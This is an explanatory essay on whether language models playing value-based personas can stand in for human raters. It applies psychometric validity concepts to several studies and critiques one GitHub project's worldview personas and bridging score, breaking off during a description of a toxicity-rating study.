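# Whether language models role-playing a set of values can stand in for human raters who hold those values

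## What a persona rater is and what would make it valid

A persona rater is a language model instructed to rate items as a person with a stated set of values or a stated identity would. The items may be social media comments, policy statements or chatbot answers, and the instruction may describe a libertarian, a devout Catholic or a nationalist. Researchers use the scores in place of scores from people. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so its scores might reflect what people with those values would say, or only how the training text portrays them.

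One reason to use persona raters anyway is that human raters are expensive. A developer who wants to know how people across the political spectrum react to a chatbot's answer about immigration needs enough raters from each part of the spectrum to average out individual quirks, and needs their ratings again whenever the chatbot changes. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes recruiting members of every relevant group as costly, slow and sometimes impossible, especially for small or hard-to-reach populations.

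Pooling everyone into one average rater, the usual shortcut, hides disagreement. If half a panel gives an answer 5 and the other half gives it 1, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had given it 3. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that standard training on human preferences fits AI systems to an average person and so treats the variation between people as noise. They propose evaluating systems with a jury whose members keep separate scores. They say a model might approximate the jurors, though ideally human annotators would check the evaluation.

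### How a persona produces a score

In an invented example, a researcher gives a language model a prompt that opens with a value description. It says that adults should run their own lives and that the state should do little beyond stopping force and fraud. The prompt then presents the item to be rated, a chatbot's answer to the question of whether cities should license food stalls: "Yes. Licences keep customers safe, and a small fee pays for the inspections." It ends by asking how acceptable a person with these values would find the answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). The model returns a 2. The researcher then changes only the value description, using one that puts protecting the community ahead of individual choice, and the model returns a 4.

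A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The value description shifts those probabilities, making "2" likelier and "4" less likely. The rater model (the one playing the personas, not the chatbot under evaluation) produces this shift from whatever associations it learned in training between libertarian-sounding language and opinions about licensing, without any libertarian reading the answer.

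Small changes of wording can change the task. The prompt above asks for one person's reaction, while Amin and colleagues ask models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. That is perspective-taking, which means estimating how a group would judge an item rather than judging it oneself.

The technique comes from simulated survey samples. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 thousands of first-person backstories from real participants in American surveys and called the results "silicon samples". They proposed the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model mirrors the attitudes of different groups, but did not conclude that a model can simulate a specific individual. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated samples from the much newer GPT 5.4 still diverged meaningfully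 from human ones.

### Values, labels and records

The food-stall persona consists only of values. Many personas instead start from demographic labels (age, sex, region, education), and the model has to infer what someone like that would believe. For a digital twin, the prompt contains one real person's records, such as past survey answers or interview transcripts. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes both as common ways to simulate participants in experiments.

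In practice, these kinds of persona overlap. In one of the GPT-3 backstories, the speaker describes himself as conservative and a strong Republican, which is much closer to a statement of values than his age is. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) includes political ideology, party and religious attendance among the 14 variables of its "demographics only" personas. So when a demographic persona does well, it may be partly because its description includes information about values.

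*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a model could predict a rater's remaining ratings from some of their past ratings, a short description of their values, or demographic facts. Another model wrote the value description from the same past ratings. Past ratings predicted best. The value descriptions kept more than 70% of the usable information in the past ratings, and demographics generally added little. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American political survey questions, where party affiliation alone was highly predictive and demographics beat the value descriptions.

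That ordering is encouraging for personas built on values, but the descriptions came from each rater's own behaviour on the same kind of task, and the predicting model had trained on human ratings. A worldview that a researcher writes in a few lines from general knowledge has neither advantage.

The right human comparison also depends on the kind of persona. A digital twin should be compared with the person it represents, and a demographic persona with members of that demographic group. A persona made of values should be compared with value-matched people, meaning human raters whose own measured values correspond to those in the prompt. Comparing a "libertarian" persona with registered Republicans would mix up errors in the persona with differences between libertarianism and the Republican Party.

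### Construct, convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they test for attributes that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety or hostility, that people have according to a theory and that a test score is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which the score actually reflects that attribute.

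Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no such relation.) That correlation is enough for forecasting sweaty palms, but not for claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, while its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible. With these further results, anxiety looks like a good explanation and ambition a poor one.

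The persona's rating of 2 for the food-stall answer also has to be checked against rival explanations. The construct it is meant to measure is roughly how acceptable people with libertarian values find the answer. The rater model might instead be marking down any text that mentions fees, or reproducing a caricature of libertarians that real libertarians would reject.

Personas are meant to rate new items that no human panel has seen. Confidence in those ratings depends on knowing why the personas and people agreed on earlier items, which is a question of construct validity. A persona rater also fits Cronbach and Meehl's simpler category of concurrent validity, which covers a test proposed as a substitute for another, but a correlation with human raters does not by itself explain why they agreed.

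The human scores need scrutiny too. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) warn that agreement with human judgment is only as good as the judgment itself. They examined three papers that used language models to grade fluency on the same well-known collection of text summaries. Only one used the collection's own definition of fluency, and the papers replaced its 1 to 5 scale with others, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100.

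Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the general idea into two checks. Convergent validity requires that independent methods of measuring the same thing agree. Discriminant validity requires that a measure not agree too closely with measures of different things. They show why both matter with a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty and other traits and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the word-association test. The children were apparently reporting mostly whether they thought well of someone, whichever trait they were asked to rate.

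For persona raters, convergent validity means that a persona's ratings agree with those of the people it is meant to represent, and discriminant validity means that the persona agrees more with its own group than with other groups. If a libertarian persona correlates 0.6 with libertarian raters but also 0.6 with socialist raters, its ratings may reflect only qualities that both groups like, such as clear writing and good manners. Discriminant validity can be tested only on items where the two groups differ, because on other items, such as a soup recipe, even a perfect libertarian persona would match both groups.

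A persona can also separate groups too neatly. Cronbach and Meehl expect members of different groups to overlap on a valid test, and they treat a near-perfect match between score and group as a warning sign. Some real libertarians want food stalls inspected. If every run of the libertarian persona scores the licensing answer below every run of the communitarian persona, the personas probably differ more than the real groups do.

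### Steady scores and plausible scores

Getting the same number when the prompt is repeated shows that a persona rater is reliable, not that it is valid. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring something, and validity as agreement between two very different ways.

A model judge can be consistent and still agree with humans barely more than chance would predict. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) asked five models, without personas, to pick the better of two chatbot answers in 4,000 comparisons on which a human user had already voted. On a subset that each model judged three times, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached the same verdict all three times for 81% of the comparisons. Its agreement with the human votes was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each comparison had only one human vote, so noise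 in the votes lowers every model's agreement, but the other four models scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on the same votes.

A steady verdict can even be a sign of a faulty judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck on one reading. In the study, seven models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after the claims were edited. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, the verdict stayed the same under 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed under only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. The same test would suit a persona. A libertarian persona's rating should drop if "a small fee" becomes "a two-year waiting list", and should stay the same if only the punctuation changes.

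Plausibility, which measurement theorists call face validity, is also weak evidence. Argyle and colleagues showed people short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by survey respondents and some by GPT-3. The readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to be human-written. But readers see one list at a time, and many faults show only across a whole set of answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a workplace questionnaire using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The models got the direction of most relationships right. But a simple statistical classifier could distinguish every model's answers from the human ones almost perfectly, partly because the simulated employees used a narrower range of the scale.

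A persona's answers can be too accurate to represent the people it simulates. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) apply Cronbach and Meehl's framework to digital twins. They gave the twins a classic test in which an irrelevant number sways people's estimates of how many countries Africa has. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases. Although nearly all of these answers are correct, together they badly misrepresent the few thousand ordinary Americans the twins were meant to simulate.

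### Four things a persona might stand in for

Whether a persona rater is valid depends on what it replaces. It could replace one person's rating, the group mean judgment (the average rating that members of a group would give an item), the spread of the group's ratings, or the ranking of AI systems that a human panel would produce. A persona can be valid for one of these purposes but not another, even in a small example. In this example, five people who share a worldview rate one answer, and a researcher builds two sets of personas, each with one persona per person.

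| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Steady personas | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Scattered personas | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |

The steady personas come within 0.2 points of the group mean, but they miss individual ratings by 1.4 points on average. They also show no disagreement, although the group's ratings run from one end of the scale to the other and nobody in the group gave a 3. The scattered personas reproduce both the mean and the spread exactly, but they miss individual ratings by more, 2.4 points on average.

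Personas can closely match a human panel's average scores and still rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose that over many items the panel gives system A an average of 3.4 and system B 3.2. Personas that average 3.3 for A and 3.4 for B are within 0.2 points of the panel on each system, but they rank B first. Personas that average 4.4 for A and 4.2 for B rank the systems correctly, even though both scores are a full point too high.

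Real data look much like the steady row. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from the profile of one respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared two models' answers to 15 attitude questions with those respondents' own answers. The correlations were only 0.28 and 0.26. The models' answers correlated more strongly, at 0.59 and 0.55, with the typical answer for someone of that profile, which Suchecki and Florès estimated from the human data. The real respondents' answers correlated only 0.44 with that typical answer, since individuals differ from what is typical of their group.

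Peng and colleagues found similarly weak predictions of individuals, even with much more detailed information about each person. Their twins drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions, but across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the person's. Personas with demographics alone reached about 0.15. The twins averaged 75% on a measure of "accuracy" based on how close their answers were to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. But random answers scored 63% on that measure, and a model with no information about the person scored 73%.

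Flattening, the steady row's fault, means that personas vary less in their opinions than the group's real members do. In the European data, a person's profile accounted for about 19% of the variation in human answers, so people with the same profile still disagreed a great deal. Repeated runs of the same persona produced variation equal to only 12% of that remainder. Flattening is harmless, and perhaps even helpful, for estimating the group's mean judgment, but it disqualifies personas for what Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap calls distributional pluralism, where a model should give each answer as often as the population does.

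A researcher cannot infer how well a judge ranks systems from its agreement with humans on single items. In Han and Kim's study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only modestly with individual human votes, at 0.27, yet a ranking of nine chatbots based on its verdicts ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs differently from the human ranking. The ranking based on GPT-6 Luna's verdicts differed on 15 pairs. Errors that affect all systems equally cancel out in a ranking, but a consistent preference for one developer's style does not. Nine systems are a small sample, and none of these judges was playing a persona, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a libertarian or nationalist persona would rank anything.

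Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Amin and colleagues argue in favor of persona raters, on the grounds that a model can estimate a group's mean judgment more accurately than the ratings of a few real members can. Suchecki and Florès cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) for the objection that language models misrepresent and flatten the groups they portray, so a persona's score may reflect an outsider's idea of the group. Hullman and colleagues argue that simulated answers can support firm conclusions about people only when combined with a sample of real human answers and a statistical correction for the difference between the two.

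## One direct test: worldview personas compared with people who share their views

In *LLM Pluralism Evaluation* (2026), the GitHub developer willjgriff had a language model rate AI answers to contested questions from the perspective of each of eight worldviews. People with similar worldviews then rated the same answers. The project had only 74 participants by late May 2026, and willjgriff describes the human part as unfinished. Still, its personas consist of little besides values, and it used a questionnaire about the human raters' own values to label their worldviews. That makes it a closer test of worldview personas than the studies by Peng and colleagues or Suchecki and Florès, who built personas from survey records.

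### The answers and the persona prompts

The first run used 18 questions, three on each of six topics: economic redistribution, individual versus collective rights, cultural and religious values, technology, global versus national identity, and AI itself. One question asks whether wealthy people should pay significantly more tax, and another asks whether the United Nations should have binding authority over national climate policy. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast each answered every question, for a total of 54 answers. All three models are well behind today's. Their instructions limited each answer to 80 words and discouraged hedging, because willjgriff wanted answers that committed to a position.

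A model made by Mistral then played all the personas, which formed four opposed pairs: Libertarian and Collectivist, Religious and Secularist, Nationalist and Globalist, Tech Optimist and Tech Sceptic. Each prompt opens with a few sentences of values. The Nationalist, for example, puts citizens before non-citizens and believes that global institutions often undermine democratic sovereignty. The prompt then describes the rater as not trying to be fair or balanced, and instructs it to identify anything in the answer that someone with this worldview would find objectionable. It includes no instruction to identify things such a person would like.

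Each of the eight prompts then says when to give a low score, on a scale from 1 (deeply unreasonable or unfair) to 5 (fully reasonable and fair). The Libertarian's rule reads, "If the response promotes redistribution or state control score it 1 or 2." Some of the other rules are broader. The Collectivist must give a 1 or 2 to an answer that merely fails to acknowledge systemic inequality. No prompt describes what should earn a 4 or a 5.

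The prompts also require the model to give its score as the first word of the output and explain it afterward. The model therefore can't write down its objections before scoring, although the prompt instructs it to identify them first. After reading a sample of answers alongside their ratings, willjgriff concluded that the Libertarian persona was raising concrete ideological concerns and not just reacting to keywords. The explanations are weaker evidence of this than they appear, because the model wrote each one after giving the score.

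### The bridging score

The aim was to find answers that people with opposed values would all accept. To measure this, willjgriff gave each answer a bridging score:

bridging score = mean(scores) − λ × SD(scores)

The scores are those the personas gave that answer. SD is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their mean, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. Suppose λ is 0.5. If six personas all give an answer a 3, its bridging score is 3. If three give it a 1 and three give it a 5, the mean is still 3, but the standard deviation is 2, so the bridging score falls to 2.

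The idea comes from Community Notes, the system that adds reader-written context to posts on X (formerly Twitter). *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), named after the system's original title, describes a more elaborate calculation. It predicts each rating as the sum of four parts: how favorable ratings are overall, how lenient the rater is, how helpful the note is in general, and how well the note's viewpoint fits the rater's. The algorithm estimates the viewpoints from past ratings, so nobody has to label the raters in advance. A note's final score is its general helpfulness after accounting for the other three parts.

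The simpler formula has no term for leniency, so a persona that is harsh or lenient about everything adds to the apparent disagreement over every answer. Two of the eight personas came close to this. The Religious persona gave about 95% of answers a 1 or 2, and the Secularist gave about 85% a 4 or 5. Both patterns held in three separate runs, and willjgriff dropped the pair because neither persona's ratings distinguished one kind of answer from another. In the example above, adding one persona that always gives a 1 and another that always gives a 5 would lower the unanimous answer's score from 3 to 2.5 and leave the divided answer's at 2, halving the difference between them.

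Dropping the two personas that failed screening before the survey was reasonable, but it limits how far the human results generalize, because the people surveyed tested only the six that passed. A researcher who uses a new worldview prompt without screening it should expect worse results than those six produced.

With the six remaining personas, Claude had the highest average bridging score at about 2.86, followed by GPT at 2.63 and Grok at 2.60. The error bars overlapped, and willjgriff does not claim a firm ranking. Answers about global versus national identity scored lowest, averaging about 2.19. In a larger run with 36 questions and six models, every model scored between 2.50 and 2.86, again with overlapping error bars.

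### Matching people to the personas

For the human study, willjgriff built a web survey with a questionnaire that scored participants on four axes, one for each pair of personas. Participants then rated the reasonableness of about nine answers each on average. willjgriff grouped them by the axis on which they scored most strongly, and excluded people who rated nothing and "Centrists", who scored below 2 on every axis. This left 64 participants and 572 of the 656 ratings.

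Some of the labels fit loosely. Secularism was the strongest commitment of 28 participants, but it no longer had a persona. They were moved to the group for their second-strongest axis, or excluded as Centrists if that score was too low. Someone could also count as a Libertarian with an economic score of only 2 out of 4, if no other non-religious axis was higher. The Libertarian persona "strongly values" economic freedom and limited government. Many participants therefore matched their persona in the direction of their values, but probably not in strength.

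For each group, willjgriff averaged its members' ratings of each answer and correlated those averages with the scores from the group's own persona.

| Group | People | Correlation with own persona |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 11 | +0.47 |
| Nationalist | 9 | +0.41 |
| Tech Sceptic | 14 | +0.36 |
| Collectivist | 20 | +0.21 |
| Globalist | 5 | +0.14 |
| Tech Optimist | 5 | +0.08 |

All six correlations are positive, with a mean of +0.28, and willjgriff concludes from this that the personas represent human raters "directionally" on every axis tested and that the top four correlations are distinguishable from chance.

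Three of them probably are. The survey covered only the first run's questions, so each correlation is based on at most 54 answers. With 54 answers, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.27 or stronger, positive or negative, one time in twenty. The Collectivist correlation of 0.21 is below that threshold and would need nearly 90 answers to meet the same standard. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher than 0.27, because three models answered each question and their answers are often similar.

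Noise in the human ratings pulls the personas' correlations toward zero. The 11 Libertarians gave roughly 100 ratings, or about two for each of the 54 answers if they were spread evenly, which is too few to estimate the group's mean judgment well. The Libertarian persona may therefore agree with libertarians in general better than its correlation of 0.47 suggests, but estimating how much better requires a proper correction for noise.

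Convergent validity is therefore modest but real for three of the personas. Discriminant validity is weaker. The Nationalist persona correlated +0.41 with human Nationalists, but +0.42 with human Libertarians and +0.25 with human Tech Optimists. These figures give no reason to match the persona with Nationalists rather than Libertarians. As willjgriff acknowledges, it may reflect a general conservative-leaning reaction that several groups share.

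The overlap could also come from the human participants. Each participant got a single label, so someone with strong views on both taxes and borders was placed in only one group but still held both sets of views. If the human Libertarians and human Nationalists agreed closely with each other, an accurate Nationalist persona would match both. The correlation between the two human groups would help show whether they did, but willjgriff reports only how each human group compares with the personas.

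The results were better on the economic axis. Human Libertarians' ratings correlated +0.47 with the Libertarian persona's and −0.39 with the Collectivist persona's, so these personas' ratings reflected more than clear writing that everyone likes. The two results are not independent, because the personas' ratings correlated −0.66 with each other, and anyone who agrees with one will tend to disagree with the other. Still, a valid pair of opposed personas should produce this pattern. willjgriff found it less consistently outside the economic axis.

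### Whether the human ratings confirm a progressive lean

The project's main finding is that the tested models give progressive-leaning answers. GPT's answers received an average rating of 4.39 from the Globalist persona and 1.72 from the Libertarian persona. According to willjgriff, the human ratings show the same lean, because Libertarian and Nationalist participants gave the lowest average ratings.

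The reported averages do not support that claim. Human Libertarians averaged 3.49 and human Nationalists 3.38, but human Globalists averaged 3.20, lower than either. The write-up mentions this inversion of the expected order as an exception. This exception matters because the Globalist persona's high scores were the strongest sign of the lean. The medians do not divide along political lines either. They were 3 for Nationalists and Globalists and 4 for the other four groups, including Libertarians and Collectivists.

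The answers people saw may be part of the explanation. The survey gave each group a selection weighted toward answers that varied on that group's axis. Nationalists and Globalists would have seen more answers on immigration and sovereignty, where the models tended to take sides, and both groups could easily have disliked what they read. That would explain why two groups at opposite ends of the same axis were both low, which a progressive lean would not.

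The selection also makes the averages harder to compare directly. The Globalist persona's average of 4.15 is the mean of its averages for the three models, so it covers all 54 answers. The five human Globalists gave about nine ratings each, or around 45 in total, which is too few to cover every answer. Some of the 0.95-point gap between the persona and the people could come from the different mix of answers, and some from the quirks of five individuals.

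The political sorting of the personas is not stable either. In discussing the first run's results, willjgriff groups the Tech Optimist with the progressive-leaning personas, but in discussing an earlier set of milder prompts, groups it with the conservative-leaning ones. With only six personas, reclassifying one can change how strong a lean looks.

There is much better human evidence that a lean exists. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 political issues, and grouped them by their own position on each issue. Participants did not know which model wrote each answer. On an approval scale from 0 to 1, GPT 5.4's default answers averaged 0.72 among participants on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the more conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama models leaned the same way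 by 0.06 to 0.11. Grok was close to even, at 0.61 and 0.60.

So the personas probably got the direction of the gap right for most models, but they seem to have greatly exaggerated its size. A gap of 0.12 on that scale is about half a point on a five-point scale, while the Globalist and Libertarian personas' ratings of GPT differed by 2.67 points. The two studies used different models, questions and groups, so they can't be compared exactly, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. The personas' ratings also showed Grok leaning the same way as the other models, with low scores from the Libertarian and high scores from the Globalist, whereas Stray and colleagues' participants on both sides rated a later Grok model about equally.

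The larger study also gives a reason to be careful with labels such as "Nationalist". Stray and colleagues found that many people mixed liberal and conservative positions, and that views on labor unions and the death penalty were largely unrelated to the main liberal-conservative divide. Knowing someone's strongest axis is therefore often not enough to predict how they will react to an answer on another subject.

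### Whether the scoring rule made the personas extreme

The personas also exaggerated the differences between groups. For the three groups with both persona and human averages reported, the persona averages ran from 2.24 (Libertarian) to 4.15 (Globalist), a range of 1.91 points, while the human averages had a range of 0.29.

The rule about giving a 1 or 2 is an obvious possible cause. GPT opened one answer with "Governments should own and operate essential services", which falls under the Libertarian's rule. A real libertarian might think that answer wrong but calmly argued, and give it a 3 for reasonableness. The persona's instructions don't allow a 3, and willjgriff's account of the survey mentions no such rule for the human participants.

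The Libertarian persona appears to have given 1s and 2s often. Its scores for GPT averaged 1.72. The write-up at one point attributes this average to the three answers on redistribution, but three whole-number scores cannot average 1.72. The average must cover all 18 answers, with scores adding up to 31, which means at least 12 of them were a 1 or a 2. Several questions besides those on redistribution concern state power, such as mandatory vaccination and government control of diets, so the persona was not necessarily misapplying its rule. But a rater that gives at least two-thirds of a model's answers one of the two lowest scores has little room to distinguish mildly objectionable answers from outrageous ones.

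*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) shows that a single line in a prompt can have this much influence. In one test on programming problems, a model judge gave the maximum score 65.7% of the time when told to give it to fully correct or excellent answers, and 11.4% of the time without that instruction. The test concerned the top of the scale and involved no personas, but a rule about when to use the bottom could plausibly work the same way.

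In a closer parallel, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (*From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, 2026) built personas from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey, and asked the personas how warmly they felt toward each party. The prompt said "You hate" any party or politician the respondent had rated 10 or below out of 100, and "You love" any rated 90 or above. The personas' gap in warmth between their own party and the other was 15 points larger than the real respondents' gap. Removing the love and hate lines brought it down to the respondents' level.

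But the same deletion had no effect on another kind of exaggeration. Every Democratic persona still described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona described Democrats the same way, until Michailidis and colleagues also removed the line stating the persona's party. By then the warmth gap had fallen below the human figure. Prompt wording can clearly cause exaggeration, but removing one line may correct one measure without changing another.

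In willjgriff's project, the rule cannot fully explain the personas' scores. It pushes scores only downward, so it does not explain why the Globalist persona scored almost a full point higher than human Globalists did. The Nationalist persona had the same rule, but most of its scores were close to 3, while human Nationalists used the whole scale. When willjgriff gave the identical prompts to a different rater model, Llama 3.3 70B, most personas' scores clustered at 4 and 5, so the rule's effect also depends on how readily the model follows it.

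The mildness of the human groups could also explain why the personas seem to exaggerate. If a Libertarian with an economic score of 2 out of 4 rates answers less harshly than one with a 4, a persona with strong convictions should be more extreme than the group average, and some of the apparent exaggeration is accurate. Two easy checks would separate these explanations. One is to rerun the same Mistral personas on the same 54 answers with only the scoring rule deleted. The other is to compare the personas with only the most committed members of each group, although with 11 Libertarians and 9 Nationalists, there may be too few people left to average.

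### How exaggeration changes the bridging score

The bridging score subtracts a penalty for disagreement, so exaggerated personas lower it even where real people largely agree. The three groups with both averages illustrate this, with λ set to 0.5.

| | Libertarian | Nationalist | Globalist | Mean | SD | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 2.24 | 2.94 | 4.15 | 3.11 | 0.79 | 2.72 |
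| People | 3.49 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.36 | 0.12 | 3.30 |

The personas' score is 0.58 lower. About 0.25 of that comes from their lower average, and the other 0.33 from the larger penalty. The 0.58 gap is larger than the 0.36 points between the best and worst of the six models in willjgriff's larger run.

This is only an illustration because it uses each group's overall average, which can hide disagreement. The real calculation scores every answer separately and then averages the results. If Nationalists gave one answer a 5 and another a 1, and Globalists did the opposite, both groups would average 3 and the penalty would be zero, despite their disagreement on both answers. The true human bridging score is therefore probably lower than 3.30.

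Exaggeration that lowers every score equally would not change the models' ranking. The rankings stayed the same when willjgriff set λ to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Doubling the distance of each of an answer's scores from their mean has the same effect as doubling λ, so a ranking that holds from 0.25 to 0.75 can withstand a good deal of uniform exaggeration.

The amount of exaggeration in this project varied by persona. The Libertarian persona was 1.25 points harsher than its human group, while the Nationalist was 0.44 points harsher and rarely gave ratings far from 3. An answer that offends libertarians will therefore tend to receive a heavy penalty, while one that offends nationalists just as much may receive almost none. Changing λ cannot correct this, because λ multiplies the whole panel's disagreement and cannot make one persona milder or another more responsive.

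## The case for: a model can estimate a group's judgment better than a few of its members

The human Libertarians in willjgriff's survey gave only about two ratings per answer, so their ratings were a poor guide to what libertarians in general think. A researcher who can't afford a large panel has to choose between the opinions of a few group members and a model's guess about the group. The main argument for using a model is that its guess may well be closer to what the group as a whole thinks.

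Amin and colleagues make this argument most fully. They think much of the discomfort about model raters comes from a category error, in which people value a human rater as a source of lived experience but judge a model by how well it predicts an average. If the researcher wants the average, it is fair to judge both by how close they come to it. The argument doesn't require the model to have experiences or to know what any particular person thinks.

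The goal is to estimate the group's average judgment, which for a yes-or-no question is the share of the group who would say yes. Direct raters are members of the group who give their own opinions, which the researcher averages. Perspective-takers, including the model, estimate that share and need not belong to the group.

### How the error breaks down

Amin and colleagues write each perspective-taker's estimate as

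estimate = true share + bias + residual

The bias is the average error of that kind of rater, human or model, on the item. The residual is the rest of a rater's error, and it averages zero. V is the variance of the residuals, which measures how widely they scatter. γ (gamma) is the correlation between any two raters' residuals, and it is positive if they tend to err in the same direction.

If a researcher averages k estimates, the error of the average is the bias plus the average of the k residuals. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the average residual. The cross term is zero because each residual has an expected value of zero.

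That variance comes from adding up k variances of V each and k(k − 1) covariances of γV each, one for every ordered pair of raters, and dividing by k²:

variance of the average residual = [kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V / k

The whole error is therefore

expected squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Adding raters shrinks only the last term. The middle term remains because it comes from mistakes the raters share. If perspective-takers have a bias of 10 percentage points, a V of 0.04 and a γ of 0.25, the squared error stays above 0.02 no matter how many of them there are, which is a typical error of about 14 percentage points.

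Direct raters are a simpler case. If the researcher draws them at random from the group, they have no bias and no shared errors, because their opinions are what make up the average. Their only problem is that they disagree. If a share p of the group would say yes, the variance of one member's answer is p(1 − p), and averaging k members divides it by k. So one model estimate beats one group member whenever

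model's bias² + model's variance < disagreement within the group

Suppose 70% of a group would call a comment toxic. One member's yes or no counts as an estimate of 100% or 0%. Suppose also that a model's estimates average 55%, which is 15 points too low, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs.

| Source of the estimate | Expected squared error | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
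| 1 group member | 0.210 | 46 |
| 3 group members | 0.070 | 26 |
| 5 group members | 0.042 | 20 |
| 10 group members | 0.021 | 14 |
| 1 model estimate | 0.025 | 16 |
| 10 model estimates, averaged | 0.023 | 15 |

The model is wrong every time in the same direction, and it still beats eight members of the group. It loses to nine.

The model in this example is more accurate than a single member because the group is divided, which makes any one member's judgment a poor estimate of the group's. If 98% of the group would call the comment toxic, one member's squared error averages about 0.020, while a model that is 15 points off has a squared error of about 0.023. If people who share a worldview agree with one another more than people who share a gender do, a model will have a harder time estimating their group's judgment better than a few of its members.

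Running the model more times hardly helps, because repetition doesn't reduce bias. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) shows how this can mislead a researcher who treats simulated answers as answers from separate people. In its example, 40% of real people would say yes, but the model's simulated people say yes 60% of the time. With only a few simulated answers, the margin of error is wide enough to include the true 40%. With about 18, it has narrowed around 60% and no longer includes the true figure.

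Huang and colleagues estimate how many people a model can stand in for. They take questions with known human answers and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the margin of error still covers the human result nearly every time. This number varied substantially between models and subjects, so a model that can stand in for 20 people on one subject may stand in for far fewer on another.

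### Why people might have the larger bias

So far the argument concerns variance. Amin and colleagues also expect human perspective-takers to have more bias, especially when they judge on behalf of a group they don't belong to. They divide bias into two parts: a mistaken picture of who is in the group, and a mistake in turning that picture into a number. If the two parts are a and b, the squared bias is

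(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The last term makes errors in the same direction compound. A man estimating how women would react to a comment about harassment might overlook some of the women who would object most strongly, making his estimate 10 points too low. Applying his own higher threshold could lower it by another 10 points. His squared bias would then be 0.04, twice what the two errors would contribute separately. If one error had instead raised his estimate by 10 points, the two would have canceled out.

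Amin and colleagues argue that a person's identity tends to push both errors in the same direction. They suggest that in a model, the first error comes mostly from pretraining text and the second mostly from later training and the prompt, so the two are less likely to go in the same direction.

The evidence for this part of the theory is thin. People did worse when estimating the other gender's judgments, but mainly when women estimated men's. The effect was weaker when men estimated women's, as in the harassment example.

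Amin and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Tuning raised the average bias of Google's Gemma 3 12B from about 1 percentage point to about 10 and cut the model's variance from 0.033 to 0.001. A similar pair from the French developer Mistral changed in the same way. Bias and variance responded differently to training, but Amin and colleagues call this soft evidence because neither part of the bias can be observed directly. The tuned models still gave better single estimates. However, averaging many runs makes the base model's larger variance less important relative to its smaller bias.

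### One model estimate against a few people

The main test used 120 online comments, balanced by toxicity and by the group they targeted. American crowdworkers rated how toxic they personally found each comment, and the share of a group answering "toxic" or "very toxic" counted as that group's true value. Each comment had about 55 direct ratings from women and 54 from men, most of them from an earlier study by Duan and colleagues (2025). Amin and colleagues added non-binary raters but could recruit only enough for about 15 ratings per comment.

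The models and a separate set of people, the perspective-takers, estimated what percentage of each group would find the comment toxic, without seeing any of the direct ratings. The standard prompt defined five kinds of toxic language and five levels of toxicity, and required a single percentage.

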